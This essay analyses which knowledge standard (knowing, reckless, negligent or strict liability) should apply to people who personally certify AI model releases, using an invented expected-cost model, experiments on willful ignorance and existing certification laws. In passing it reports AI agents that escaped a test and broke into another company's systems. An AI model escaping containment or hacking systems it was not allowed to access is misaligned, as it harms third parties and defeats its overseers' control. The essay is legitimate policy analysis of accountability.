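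Anthropic's policy creates records that could help settle such questions. Staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. The board receives quarterly updates, and the company must tell it promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk report. But the reporting channel covers breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks a compliant release is dangerous may have to raise the concern elsewhere, perhaps in a conversation that leaves no record.

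### Is there a "reasonable evaluator"?

To judge whether a signer was negligent, a court would need to know what a careful evaluator would have done, but AI does not yet have an equivalent of engineers' building codes. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that Anthropic cannot specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, and that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment. It also describes outside review of risk reports as an experiment, because no established organizations or procedures exist for it.

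The beginnings of a standard exist. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promise to evaluate models with high scientific and technical rigor. A court could start from that promise, though experts would still have to explain what rigor required in a particular test. A standard could also come from common practice. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and repeated studies like it could show what careful developers normally do.

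Common practice may also be inadequate. Developers usually assess one model when they release it, but in a June progress report, METR (2026) favored periodic assessments of a whole company, which would also cover models in internal use. A court that accepted the industry's custom as reasonable could excuse a signer who had ignored the company's most capable model because it had not been released.

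Secrecy slows the development of better standards. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions prevent other evaluators from learning from the evidence or checking METR's reasoning. Much of the evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so careful evaluators might have disagreed even with full access.

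For now, a negligence claim would be strongest where the mistake was basic, such as failing to confirm that a supposedly sealed test was sealed. But even basic precautions can change quickly. In July 2026, AISI left internet access on as standard in its cybersecurity tests, and it has since stopped. A court would have to judge someone who signed in July by what careful evaluators knew then, although the same setup would look careless by October.

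## How each knowledge standard changes the decision to look for risks

A head of safety decides how hard to look for problems before she decides what to sign. The knowledge standard affects how hard she looks because it determines whether ignorance protects her. An invented example helps compare the standards. The only harms it counts are those to the signer herself: lost time, a smaller bonus, an angry employer or a penalty.

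- The AI model has a dangerous defect with probability 0.10.
- A test costs her 1. If there is a defect, the test finds it 60 percent of the time. It never raises a false alarm.
- If the test finds a defect, she delays the release, which costs her 20.
- If she signs and there is a defect, it comes to light half the time. She then pays 200 if she is liable.

Testing costs her 1, plus the chance of a delay:

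1 + (0.10 × 0.60 × 20) = 2.2

If she signs without testing and is liable for any defect that comes to light, her expected penalty is:

0.10 × 0.50 × 200 = 10

### Testing under each standard

Under a law that punishes only knowing falsehood, a signer who never tests faces no penalty. Her expected loss is 0 if she doesn't test and 2.2 if she does, so she doesn't test. A free test would not change her decision, because the chance of a delay would still leave her with an expected loss of 1.2. Raising the penalty tenfold wouldn't change it either, because she would never incur the penalty.

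The penalty deters lying. Once a test has found the defect, she would lose 100 on average (half of 200) by signing anyway, so she prefers to delay and lose 20. But the penalty also leads her to avoid the test, because finding the defect would force her to delay.

The doctrine of willful blindness applies only to someone who believes a fact is highly probable, so it does not close this gap for the signer, who puts the chance of a defect at 10 percent. This is a serious limitation for AI, because a signer may sincerely think a catastrophic failure is unlikely and still have good reason to check for it.

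Under a recklessness standard, the result depends on whether she has seen warnings from her staff. If she has, she is aware of the risk, and her expected loss is 10 if she signs without a test and 2.2 if she tests. (This assumes that a jury would call a 10 percent risk substantial, which seems likely if the defect could kill people.) A warning would probably also raise her estimate of the risk. At 30 percent, her expected loss would be 30 without a test and 4.6 with one. But if she arranges never to see the warnings, her expected loss is 0. A recklessness standard therefore makes her test once she has been warned, but it also gives her a reason to avoid being warned.

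Under a negligence standard, avoiding the warnings does not help the signer, because a court asks what a careful person would have done. If a careful person would have tested, not testing costs her 10. Testing costs 2.2, because she is not liable for a defect that a proper test missed. Courts may still wrongly blame her for such a defect. The probability that a defect exists and the test misses it is 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, so if courts always blamed her, the expected penalty would be 0.04 × 0.50 × 200 = 4. If they did so in a quarter of such cases, testing would cost 2.2 + 1 = 3.2, still much less than 10.

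The signer could not defend herself by showing that other developers skip the test too. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly lacked one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. If the penalty of 200 equals the harm a defect would do, the test prevents 0.06 × 0.50 × 200 = 6 of expected harm and costs 2.2. A court that applied the tugboat reasoning would expect her to run it.

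Under strict liability, the signer is penalized for every defect that comes to light, including those the test missed. Testing costs 2.2 + 4 = 6.2 and not testing costs 10, so she still tests, but she faces an expected penalty of 4 even when she works carefully.

### A test that finds almost nothing

Suppose she can also choose a weak test that costs the same 1 to run but finds only 10 percent of defects. It rarely causes a delay, so its expected cost to her is 1 + (0.10 × 0.10 × 20) = 1.2. If a law treats any test as sufficient, she can satisfy it more cheaply with the weak test than with the good one.

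A clean result from the weak test lowers the chance of a defect only from 10 percent to about 9 percent, whereas one from the good test lowers it to about 4 percent. Under strict liability she would still face an expected penalty of 9 for missed defects, which brings her total expected cost to 10.2. That is slightly more than the cost of not testing, so she would not run the weak test. With these figures, a test is worth running under strict liability only if it finds more than one defect in eight.

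| Knowledge standard | No test | Good test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Reckless, if she has read the warnings | 10 | 2.2 | 1.2 if a court accepts the test, otherwise 10.2 |
| Reckless, if she has avoided the warnings | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Negligent | 10 | 2.2 (3.2 with mistaken verdicts) | 1.2 if a court accepts the test, otherwise 10.2 |
| Strict liability | 10 | 6.2 | 10.2 |

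Negligence and recklessness therefore encourage useful tests only if courts can tell good tests from bad ones. Perrier suggests that a company would be reckless if it consciously disregarded the known limits of its procedure, and negligent if it failed to build a reasonably reliable one. Perrier's example is a company that trains a medical AI system mostly on patients from one demographic group and never builds a way to find out how it performs on others. On the same reasoning, a signer who knew that her test found only one defect in ten would be at risk under a recklessness standard, while one who never asked how good the test was would be at risk only under a negligence standard or strict liability.

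Under strict liability, a court doesn't have to judge the test. This is an advantage in AI, where experts often disagree about which evaluations are good enough. But strict liability also punishes some people who chose the best test available.

### Making the signer state what she tested

A duty to inquire can make a knowing standard much more effective. Suppose the law punishes only statements the signer knows are false, but requires her to certify that the good test ran to completion. If she skips the test and signs, she knows her statement is false, whatever she believes about the AI model.

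If investigators checked the records only after a defect was discovered, lying would cost her 10 on average, compared with 2.2 for running the test. If a regulator also checked the records behind one certificate in ten, the chance of catching her would rise from 5 percent to 14.5 percent, and the expected penalty would rise to 29. A regulator can make these checks before anyone is hurt, without having to prove what she thought about the danger. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act works in a similar way, and so would a duty to watch the inspection videos at Davis-Besse.

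The form has to name the test or set a minimum quality for it. If the signer only has to list the tests she ran, she can truthfully write "none" without consequence, unless the regulator can then refuse the certificate. If she has to confirm that she ran "an evaluation", she can choose a weak one.

A list of required tests also gives the signer little reason to look for dangers the tests don't cover. Juraku and Sugawara, cited by Kierans and colleagues, found that Japan's system for governing nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious problems persisted while companies formally complied. An AI developer could likewise run every listed test and never investigate an unfamiliar behavior that its engineers had noticed. The inquiry duty would work better if the signer also had to certify that she had asked the evaluation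 team about problems outside the listed tests and attached their answers.

### What economists have shown about liability and information

Economists have studied a more general version of this decision since the early 1990s. The main papers are Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, and another from the same year by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell. Both concern people whose activities might injure others and who can find out how dangerous those activities are before deciding how careful to be. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarize the results:

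- Under strict liability, people acquire the amount of information that is best for society and then take the right amount of care, because they bear the full cost of any accident.
- Under negligence, people may have too strong an incentive to acquire information. Someone who meets the standard of care escapes liability altogether, so information that helps them meet it is worth more to them than to society.
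- Whether a negligence rule works well depends on its details. Some rules make liability depend on whether the person sought information, as well as on how much care they took. Others consider only the care.

The invented signer has the same excess incentive to test. Suppose the penalty equals the harm and a delay costs society what it costs her. The good test prevents 6 of expected harm and causes 1.2 of expected delay, so society gains if the test costs less than 4.8. Under strict liability, she would pay up to 4.8 for it. But under a negligence rule that blames everyone who skips the test and excuses everyone who runs it, she would pay up to 8.8, because the test also frees her from liability for the defects it misses. A careful court could reduce the excess by not expecting tests that cost more than they are worth.

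Too much testing is probably a smaller problem for AI sign-offs than too little. But it still does harm if staff spend months on tests that protect the signer in court and have no time left for tests that might find something new.

The theory also assumes that the penalty matches the harm. No individual could pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people, so even strict liability would leave a signer with a weaker reason to test than society would want.

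### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation's largest omission is enforcement, because it assumes that a liable signer always pays once a defect comes to light. Under a negligence standard, if regulators acted against only one careless signer in five, not testing would cost 2, slightly less than the 2.2 for testing, and she would stop testing. Regulators would have to act in more than 22 percent of cases to change her decision. Under strict liability, the threshold would be about 37 percent, because testing removes only part of her liability. Weak enforcement is a real possibility, since the SEC has never brought a case based only on an executive's negligent certification.

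A signer may also be unable to pay the full penalty. If she owns only 30, not testing costs her at most 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 on average, so no knowledge standard makes testing worthwhile. She would even sign after finding a defect, since the average penalty of 15 is less than the 20 a delay would cost. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, which *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) discusses. Penalties such as prison and the loss of a license do not depend on how much money she has.

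Insurance can weaken a fine's effect in a different way. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that liability law gives people a reason to learn about their risks when there is no insurance, but may not give them enough reason when there is. Someone who hasn't investigated can buy cover at a price based on the average risk. Someone who investigates may find that their activity is unusually dangerous and have to pay more, so a cautious person may prefer not to find out, even if the information is free. This can happen under both strict liability and negligence.

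Insurance often protects company directors well. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite a 2006 study by Black, Cheffins and Klausner, who found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors paid out of their own pockets. But Bajtelsmit and Thistle say their analysis does not apply to uninsurable penalties, such as prison. It would apply better to a law that only fined signers and let their employers insure them. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most of the harms AI has caused so far, but this expectation does not extend to catastrophic risks.

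Insurers could also help by basing premiums on the tests a developer runs. Cheaper cover would give a signer a reason to run the good test, provided the insurer could tell it from the weak one.

The calculation also leaves out the written record of a finding, which remains after the signer delays the release and can still do harm. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI, notes that courts have long accepted a company's internal safety reports as evidence that the company knew of a danger or could have foreseen it. A lawyer might therefore advise a company not to write such reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that after cyberattacks, companies already suppress the results of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

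Fear of creating a record is more likely to deter a signer from testing when enforcement is weak. If a negligence standard were reliably enforced, each finding would have to cause her about 130 in extra legal trouble before she preferred not to test. If regulators acted against only 30 percent of careless signers, about 13 would be enough.

This fear may sometimes be misplaced, for two reasons. American product liability law treats sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed, as *Operational Agency* also notes, so a company that avoids testing may be treated as if it had tested. A record can also help a company that acted on it, and is most dangerous to one that found a problem and did nothing. Kierans and colleagues cite a study by Decker and Rauhut, whose work with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear field indicated that thorough documentation of risk management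 can significantly reduce a company's liability.

Some tests carry a legal risk of their own. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) warns that a tester who prompts a model into revealing nuclear secrets might commit a crime by receiving them. Testing a model's design for a controlled drug could also be illegal if it meant making the drug. A law that required such tests would need to protect the testers.

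False alarms also make testing less attractive. If the good test wrongly flagged 10 percent of sound models, its cost would rise from 2.2 to 4. Under a reliable negligence standard, the signer would still run it, but her employer would have more reason to press her not to.

Finally, the invented signer cares about defects only if they have consequences for her. Many people who work on AI safety would run the test without any law, but some people avoid information even when no penalty is at stake.

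### Is choosing not to know as bad as knowing?

Courts treat willful blindness as knowledge, which implies that the two deserve the same punishment. The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch defends a limited version of this idea in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019). He argues that people have a duty to inform themselves before doing something that might be harmful. On this view, someone who chooses ignorance can be as blameworthy as someone who knows, but only if the failure to find out was a serious enough breach of that duty.

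Spiekermann (2013) describes a similar duty in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*. People have "obligations of inquiry" when evidence is easy to obtain and would help them act better. These obligations exist because accurate beliefs lead to better outcomes.

Under these views, unlike under a simple test of knowledge, two equally ignorant signers may not be equally excused. Suppose one skips an hour-long test because a bad result might delay a profitable launch, and another skips a six-month study because waiting would postpone an urgent security fix. Neither knows whether the model has a defect, but the first has a much weaker excuse. Under *Global-Tech*, however, a signer who thought a catastrophic defect unlikely would not be willfully blind, even if she could have ruled it out in an hour.

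In some cases, there is good reason to penalize a signer who avoids a test less than one who signs despite knowing of a danger. The signer who knows has shown that she is willing to put others at risk, while the one who avoided the test might have stopped the release if she had learned of the danger, as the signer in the calculation would have done. But that possibility does little to help the people at risk, and it is a weak excuse for a signer who avoided the test because the result might have obliged her to stop.

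A law could follow Sarch's reasoning without treating ignorance as knowledge. It could make failing to carry out a specified check a separate offense, with a lighter penalty than lying about the result. Prosecutors would then not have to argue that a signer who deliberately avoided looking for a risk actually knew about it.

### Experiments on people who prefer not to know

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) tested whether people avoid free information that might make them feel obliged to be generous. Each participant chose between two options that paid the participant and an anonymous second person. In the basic version, option A paid the participant $6 and the other person $1, and option B paid each of them $5. About 74 percent chose B, giving up $1 so that the other person would get $4 more.

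In a second version, participants knew that A would pay them $6 and B $5, but not what the other person would receive. The other person's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, in which case A was better for both. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button. According to Spiekermann, 44 percent did not click, and 86 percent of those chose A. Among participants who clicked and learned that A would pay the other person less, only 25 percent chose it.

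Dana and colleagues concluded that many people behave fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann mentions that some participants may instead think they have less of a duty to be fair when they are uncertain. Under either explanation, participants found it easier to choose the extra dollar when they left the result unseen.

Later studies confirm the pattern. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) combined experiments with 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. About 40 percent of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic behavior was 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid this information than when they were given it.

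*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) found that the share of people who avoid information ranged from 16 to 73 percent across 14 published studies, with a median of 44 percent. Some later experiments in other settings found no effect, including some with Norwegian participants and some in which people donated money. Some participants may also have stayed ignorant because they were not paying attention.

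These results suggest that the calculation overestimates avoidance in some cases and underestimates it in others. It predicts that every signer will avoid the test under a knowing standard, yet more than half of the participants in the original experiment looked. It also predicts that nobody will avoid useful information without a financial reason, yet Grossman and Hua cite experiments in which some participants stayed ignorant even though it cost them money. But the participants were risking a few dollars in a short game. A head of safety has professional training, colleagues who may ask questions and far more to lose, so the percentages should not be applied to her.

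A legislature may find the conditions that change people's behavior more useful than the percentages. In one of the experiments Grossman and Hua review, ignorance fell sharply when participants had to choose whether to see the information, and fell further when they would see it unless they opted out. Time pressure made ignorance more common. A sign-off procedure could apply both findings by showing the signer the full test results and any staff objections before the signature box, and by requiring several days between the last result and the signature. The signer could still leave the material unread, but she would find it harder to claim that she had no chance to read it.

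Choosing not to know can give a decision-maker some protection from punishment. In *Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?*, Bartling, Engl and Weber (2013) let a third person punish the decision-maker after seeing the decision and the payments. When the outcome was unfair, the third person gave less punishment to decision-makers who had chosen not to know than to those who had looked and then made the same choice. The pattern reversed when the outcome was not unfair.

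This is a problem for laws that penalize signers only after a disaster. A jury that shares these attitudes might be more lenient toward a signer who did not look for dangers than toward one who found the danger and signed anyway, even though both released the same model. But the participants also objected to deliberate ignorance when it had done no harm, which suggests that the public might accept a penalty for skipping a required test even if the model turned out to be safe.

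### Companies that discourage research into harm

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to show that a company has avoided learning something, because a study nobody carried out leaves little evidence. Many of the best-documented allegations concern Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They include hiding findings and stopping studies before they began. A knowing standard can apply to hidden findings because the company already knows them, but a company that stops a study may never acquire the knowledge that standard requires.

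More of the allegations are about hidden findings. Documents leaked by former Meta employee Frances Haugen revealed extensive internal research on Instagram's harmful effects, including on teenagers' mental health. In August 2026, lawyers for 29 US states accused Meta of covering up research that showed Instagram was addictive for teenagers (Kerr, 2026, *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*). The same month, Euronews reported a whistleblower's testimony in *Meta 'knew and did nothing,' whistleblower reveals in child safety trial* (2026).

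Two other allegations are closer to the case of a signer who does not test. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes reports that Meta's lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children using virtual reality headsets, because it might cause trouble with regulators. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reported that, according to newly unredacted court documents, the company had rejected internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health.

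Meta disputes this, calling the allegations about its virtual reality division a false narrative assembled from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in that division since the start of 2022, including studies of young people's safety. A company determined to know nothing would not approve so many studies, but lawyers could still have steered researchers away from the most sensitive questions.

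A senior Meta data analyst also defended keeping research private. He told a Tennessee jury that he had seen during a famous leak how such research could be "misinterpreted and misrepresented", according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. The concern is reasonable, because a preliminary finding can look like proof of harm in a headline. But it only supports keeping some research confidential, not deciding against doing it.

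The lawsuits may strengthen the incentive to avoid research. The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026) reported in January that cases in California were exposing documents that embarrassed technology companies. An executive who watched those trials could conclude that a company should act on its findings sooner, or that it should produce fewer of them. Producing fewer findings is safer under a knowing standard, but under a well-enforced negligence standard the missing research could count against the company.

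There is less evidence about AI developers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may keep developers from thoroughly studying the harms of products already in use, or from publishing what they find. It cites lawsuits accusing Character.AI of offering addictive chatbots that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Those lawsuits concern harm to users and do not by themselves show that anyone at the company discouraged research.

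In 2026, however, Anthropic searched its own test transcripts for attacks on real systems and published what it found. Its competitor OpenAI had already made a similar disclosure, which may have influenced Anthropic as much as any law.

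## Which standard suits which statement about an AI system

A law that requires a signature must specify what the signer states, which checks must happen before signing, and what an accuser must prove about the signer's knowledge. Existing laws and bills differ on all three.

| Who signs | What they state | Required checks | Knowledge standard | Consequence for the signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official at a US drug company | The data are true "to the best of my knowledge" | A review, with no set method | Knowing | Up to 5 years in prison |
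| EU Qualified Person | The batch meets the law and its approval | Detailed knowledge of the process, or well-founded reliance on others | Varies by country; Germany punishes intent and negligence | Suspension; in Germany, up to 3 years in prison |
| Engineer acting for the FAA | Listed documents satisfy listed regulations | Examination of those documents | Knowing for prison, none for removal | Prison or removal |
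| Licensed engineer, under the model law | The design meets professional standards | Personal supervision of the work | Knowing for false certification, negligence for poor engineering | Loss of license |
| Employee answering the nuclear regulator | The information is complete and accurate | None specified | Knowing, but willful blindness counts only for prison | Prison or a ban from nuclear work |
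| Chief executive and finance chief of a US public company | The accounts are fair and the controls work | Design and evaluation of the controls | Knowing for prison, unsettled for civil penalties | Fines, bans and up to 20 years in prison |
| Senior manager at a British bank | Nothing about soundness, only a list of responsibilities | Reasonable steps to prevent breaches | Negligence | Fine or ban |
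| Senior executive of an AI developer, under California's SB 1047 (June 2024 draft, never enacted) | The developer complied, with an assessment of hazards | The bill's tests and safety protocol | Knowing, with some risk for swearing without knowing | Conviction for perjury |
| Lead auditor of an AI developer in Illinois | The results of the audit | Accepted auditing standards | None stated | None in the Act |
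| Lead assessment partner, under the federal FRONTIER Act (a bill) | The report is accurate and omits nothing material | An assessment under federal rules | None in the bill; knowing under section 1001 | Up to 5 years in prison |

Under the American laws, signers generally go to prison for a false statement only if they knew it was false, while a regulator can often revoke a license or end an appointment for a lesser fault. In nuclear regulation, though, a ban is harder to obtain than a conviction. Signers can be penalized for carelessness mainly where the law also specifies what they must do. Engineers must supervise the design and senior bankers must take reasonable steps, so an accuser can point to something they failed to do.

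The only AI measure in the table that named an executive as the signer never became law. The other two have an outsider sign and set no penalty for that person. SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act include judgments about catastrophic risk, which are mostly absent from the older certificates. For example, a drug company's official vouches for the data, and the regulator decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

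### Four positions on punishing the signer

The narrowest standard punishes only statements the signer knows are false. An honest person can always obey that rule, and prosecutors cannot use hindsight to turn a failed prediction into a crime. Critics of the officer rule in food and drug law make the strongest published case against going further. They object to convictions without proof of personal fault, for example in the Federalist Society's 2012 article.

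Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, argues that AI calls for extra caution because many people shape a model's behavior, including those who produce its data, rank its outputs, write its principles and set the thresholds for testing it. This makes it hard to tell who is responsible for a failure, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. Singhal thinks people should still be held accountable, but according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene.

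These arguments are strong against imprisoning someone who did nothing wrong, but weaker against fining someone for carelessness. They also don't solve the main problem with a knowing standard, which is that a signer can protect herself by not testing.

Adding recklessness would also cover a signer who gambles with other people's safety, without requiring the accuser to prove how she expected the gamble to turn out. Securities law already applies this standard to people who mislead investors. According to Frantz Ward's *Boards, Executives, and the Law* (2026), a law firm's guide, courts treat a "deliberately reckless" omission as enough for fraud.

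Giorgos Tsetis, who cofounded the hair supplement company Nutrafol and invests in Anthropic and xAI, proposes roughly a recklessness standard in *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026). He would punish leaders who know their systems pose serious risks and release them anyway, ignore their safety teams' warnings or hide problems. He would not punish every failure, and he leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. He would also punish leaders who underfund their safety teams, which goes beyond recklessness because an executive can underfund a team without suspecting any particular danger.

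A negligence standard would cover that executive. The main argument for it is that finding out is part of the signer's job. Tsetis writes that a checklist tells a company what to test, but "personal exposure makes you worry about what isn't on the list". This is one founder's recollection, but it fits the incentive model, in which only negligence or strict liability gives a signer who has received no warning a reason to test. Negligence is difficult to apply, however, because AI evaluators have few settled standards of care.

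Legislators have mostly proposed negligence standards for companies. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people sue AI developers that fail to exercise reasonable care. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that this bill and another would set back American AI and the economy. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were drafting a similar duty in September 2026, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. An individual signer would need separate rules, because she has far less money than the company and far less control over the model.

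The strictest standard would hold senior officers liable without fault, as US food and drug law does. These officers decide how many people test a model and how long the tests last. Under this rule they would gain little from ignorance, and courts would not have to decide whether a test was good enough. US food and drug law also covers supplements, so Tsetis's supplement company operated under a stricter rule than the one he proposes for AI.

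Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm has urged Congress to make AI developers and deployers strictly liable when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. This would probably take an act of Congress. University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo told Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts were generally unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law.

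Ohm's proposal is easier to defend for a company than for an officer. A company can insure itself and spread the cost of compensation over its customers, but an officer convicted despite taking every sensible precaution must bear the criminal record alone.

### The Hawley-Murphy bill on AI agents that hack

Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on its own. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems, and further incidents followed.

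The main federal hacking law is a poor fit for cases where AI agents hack without being told to. Prosecutors must show that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorized (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*), and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to hack anyone. Ohm told senators that the published accounts would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee".

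The bill would amend that law with two standards, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*:

- **Operators** would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- **Developers** would be liable for failing to implement reasonable safeguards if they knew, or had reason to know, of the agent's capabilities.

The standard for developers is close to negligence, because a developer who had reason to know could be liable without actually knowing. It is also lower than Hawley's description suggested, since Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that he wanted to make companies liable for "reckless design".

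The standard for operators is harder to interpret. If "recklessly" describes the agent, a court would have to decide what recklessness means for software, since the usual definition requires awareness of a risk. If "knowingly" applies only to running the agent, almost every operator would meet that requirement. Congress could avoid both problems by requiring proof that the operator was aware of a substantial risk of hacking.

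Both standards carry criminal and civil liability, and federal and state attorneys general could prosecute. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that Murphy said executives might face jail. If that happened under the standard for developers, an executive could go to prison for something close to negligence, which few of the laws in the table allow.

The bill concerns what companies do rather than what anyone certifies, but the incidents behind it also affect what a signer can claim not to know. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the company in the first such incident could say it did not know its agents might escape a test. For a signer, that argument supports a recklessness standard better than a knowledge standard. An executive who has read about several escapes knows that tests can fail to contain a model, but may still believe that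 this test contained it.

### Matching the standard to the statement

The four positions conflict less if each kind of statement has its own standard. A layered law could work as follows:

- **Reports of fact**, such as the number of tasks a model attempted: the signer is liable if she knew the report was false or was reckless about it. A knowing lie could lead to prison, and recklessness to a lesser criminal penalty.
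- **Statements of compliance**, such as whether the company followed its safety framework: the signer must carry out specified checks and is liable for negligence. The usual penalty would be a fine, a suspension or a ban from certifying.
- **Judgments of risk**: a good-faith exception protects the signer if she held the judgment honestly and on reasonable grounds, even if it proves wrong.

It makes sense to excuse a careless error about a fact but not one about compliance, because the signer cannot personally recount thousands of test results but can make sure that somebody did. If the law requires that check, a careless factual error will usually show up as a failure of compliance. A signer who made every check has done her job, even if the figure was still wrong.

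For this design to work, the law would have to prescribe the wording, or companies would add "we believe" to their factual claims. Even then, a signer could truthfully certify compliance with a weak safety framework. The third layer would help only if a regulator could show that no reasonable person would rely on such a framework, so regulators would still need the power to set minimum tests.

The other problem is who has to prove good faith. If the signer had to prove it, she could lose because experts disagreed about her methods. If the regulator had to prove bad faith without seeing her reasons, it would seldom succeed. A workable compromise is for the signer to produce her grounds and the regulator to prove them insincere or unreasonable. This would add little work for her if she had to attach her grounds to the certificate anyway.

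### A specimen certificate and three signers

A certificate built on this design could fit in about 100 words:

A release certificate can apply a different standard to each kind of statement. For test results, the standard is accuracy, so the signer states that the attached results match the developer's test records and that every task ran to completion except those listed. For required checks, the standard is inquiry. The signer states that they confirmed the developer made every check its safety framework requires, asked the evaluation team in writing about failures, unexplained results and objections, read every reply, and attached them all. For catastrophic risk, the standard is honest judgment, so the signer states that they judge the risk from this release to be acceptably low, for the attached reasons, and know of no undisclosed fact that seriously weakens that judgment. The signer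 also states that they can stop the release, and promises to correct the certificate within a set number of days if they learn that any part is wrong. The certificate covers only the named version and expires on a set date.

Suppose the engineer in the release example told the head of safety that 90 cyberattack tasks had broken off, and she deliberately left them off the list. Part 1 is false and she knew it, so she could go to prison. She also lied in part 3, because she knew of an undisclosed fact that undermined her judgment. If she claimed that she had not quite believed the engineer, prosecutors could still argue that she was reckless, which would not be enough under a law that punished only knowing falsehoods.

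Now suppose she asked the team for problems, the engineer replied with his memo, and she never opened it. The figures in part 1 are wrong, but she had no reason to doubt them, so she is not liable for that part. She is liable for the statement "I read every reply". If she knew that one was unread, she lied about her own conduct, which is much easier to prove than a lie about the model. If the memo got lost among hundreds of messages and she thought she had read them all, she was negligent and could face a fine or suspension.

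The wording has a gap. If the engineer had sent his memo a week before she asked and then didn't reply, she could truthfully say she had read every reply without having read the memo. Requiring an answer from each team member, even if only "nothing to report", would mostly close the gap.

Finally, suppose she tested the model well but her judgment was wrong. All 200 tasks ran, nobody objected, and an independent team repeated the tests and got the same score. A month after release, outside researchers invented a new way of prompting the model, which then solved 70 tasks. Parts 1 and 2 are true, and she held the judgment in part 3 honestly and on good grounds, so she is not liable, though she could be under strict liability.

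If the signer hears about the new result and does nothing, she breaks her promise to correct the certificate. Like an investigator's broken promise on FDA's Form 1572, this would probably not count as a false statement, so the law would have to make it a separate offense.

### Objections in practice

**The company will make a junior employee sign.** Singhal cites the idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation. Singhal thinks the opposite happens with frontier models, because people blame a model that has "gone rogue" and overlook those who built it. Requiring a signature would draw attention back to a person, but possibly to the wrong person.

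The specimen opens with "I can stop the release", which is meant to ensure that the signer has that power. A junior employee could not truthfully sign it, and neither could a head of safety whose chief executive makes the decision. The signer could collect certificates from her staff, but she would still be responsible.

Company law gives directors a reason to set up ways of hearing about danger, but it requires little of them. Frantz Ward explains that Delaware courts can hold directors liable if they set up no reporting system at all for a major risk, or consciously ignored the one they had. In 2025 Delaware's Court of Chancery let a claim proceed against the board of a drug company that had no process for showing FDA warning letters to its directors. But in 2022 the same court dismissed a claim against the board of the software company SolarWinds, whose committees had discussed cybersecurity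 but did not report to the full board before a major attack. Directors with a weak system are therefore fairly safe from liability, and blame could still fall on the signer alone.

One objection is that competent people will refuse to sign. Public companies still find finance chiefs and British banks still find senior managers, but regulators punish so few of them that this is weak evidence that people would sign under a seriously enforced law. Those still willing might be the people who worry least. Minimum qualifications, like those for a Qualified Person, would limit this problem, and the good-faith exception removes the risk that would most trouble a careful expert.

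Some refusals would be useful. If nobody who has seen the test results will certify a model, the regulator should know. It would have to find out why, since the model might be dangerous or the law might be too vague. A company should also have to disclose earlier refusals when it finds a new signer, or it could keep asking until someone agreed.

**Signers will delay releases without good reason.** The signer risks a penalty if she releases too early, while a delay mostly hurts the company and its customers. At the Senate hearing Roll Call covered, Republicans including Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the danger of falling behind China. A delay can also harm safety if the new version fixes a security flaw.

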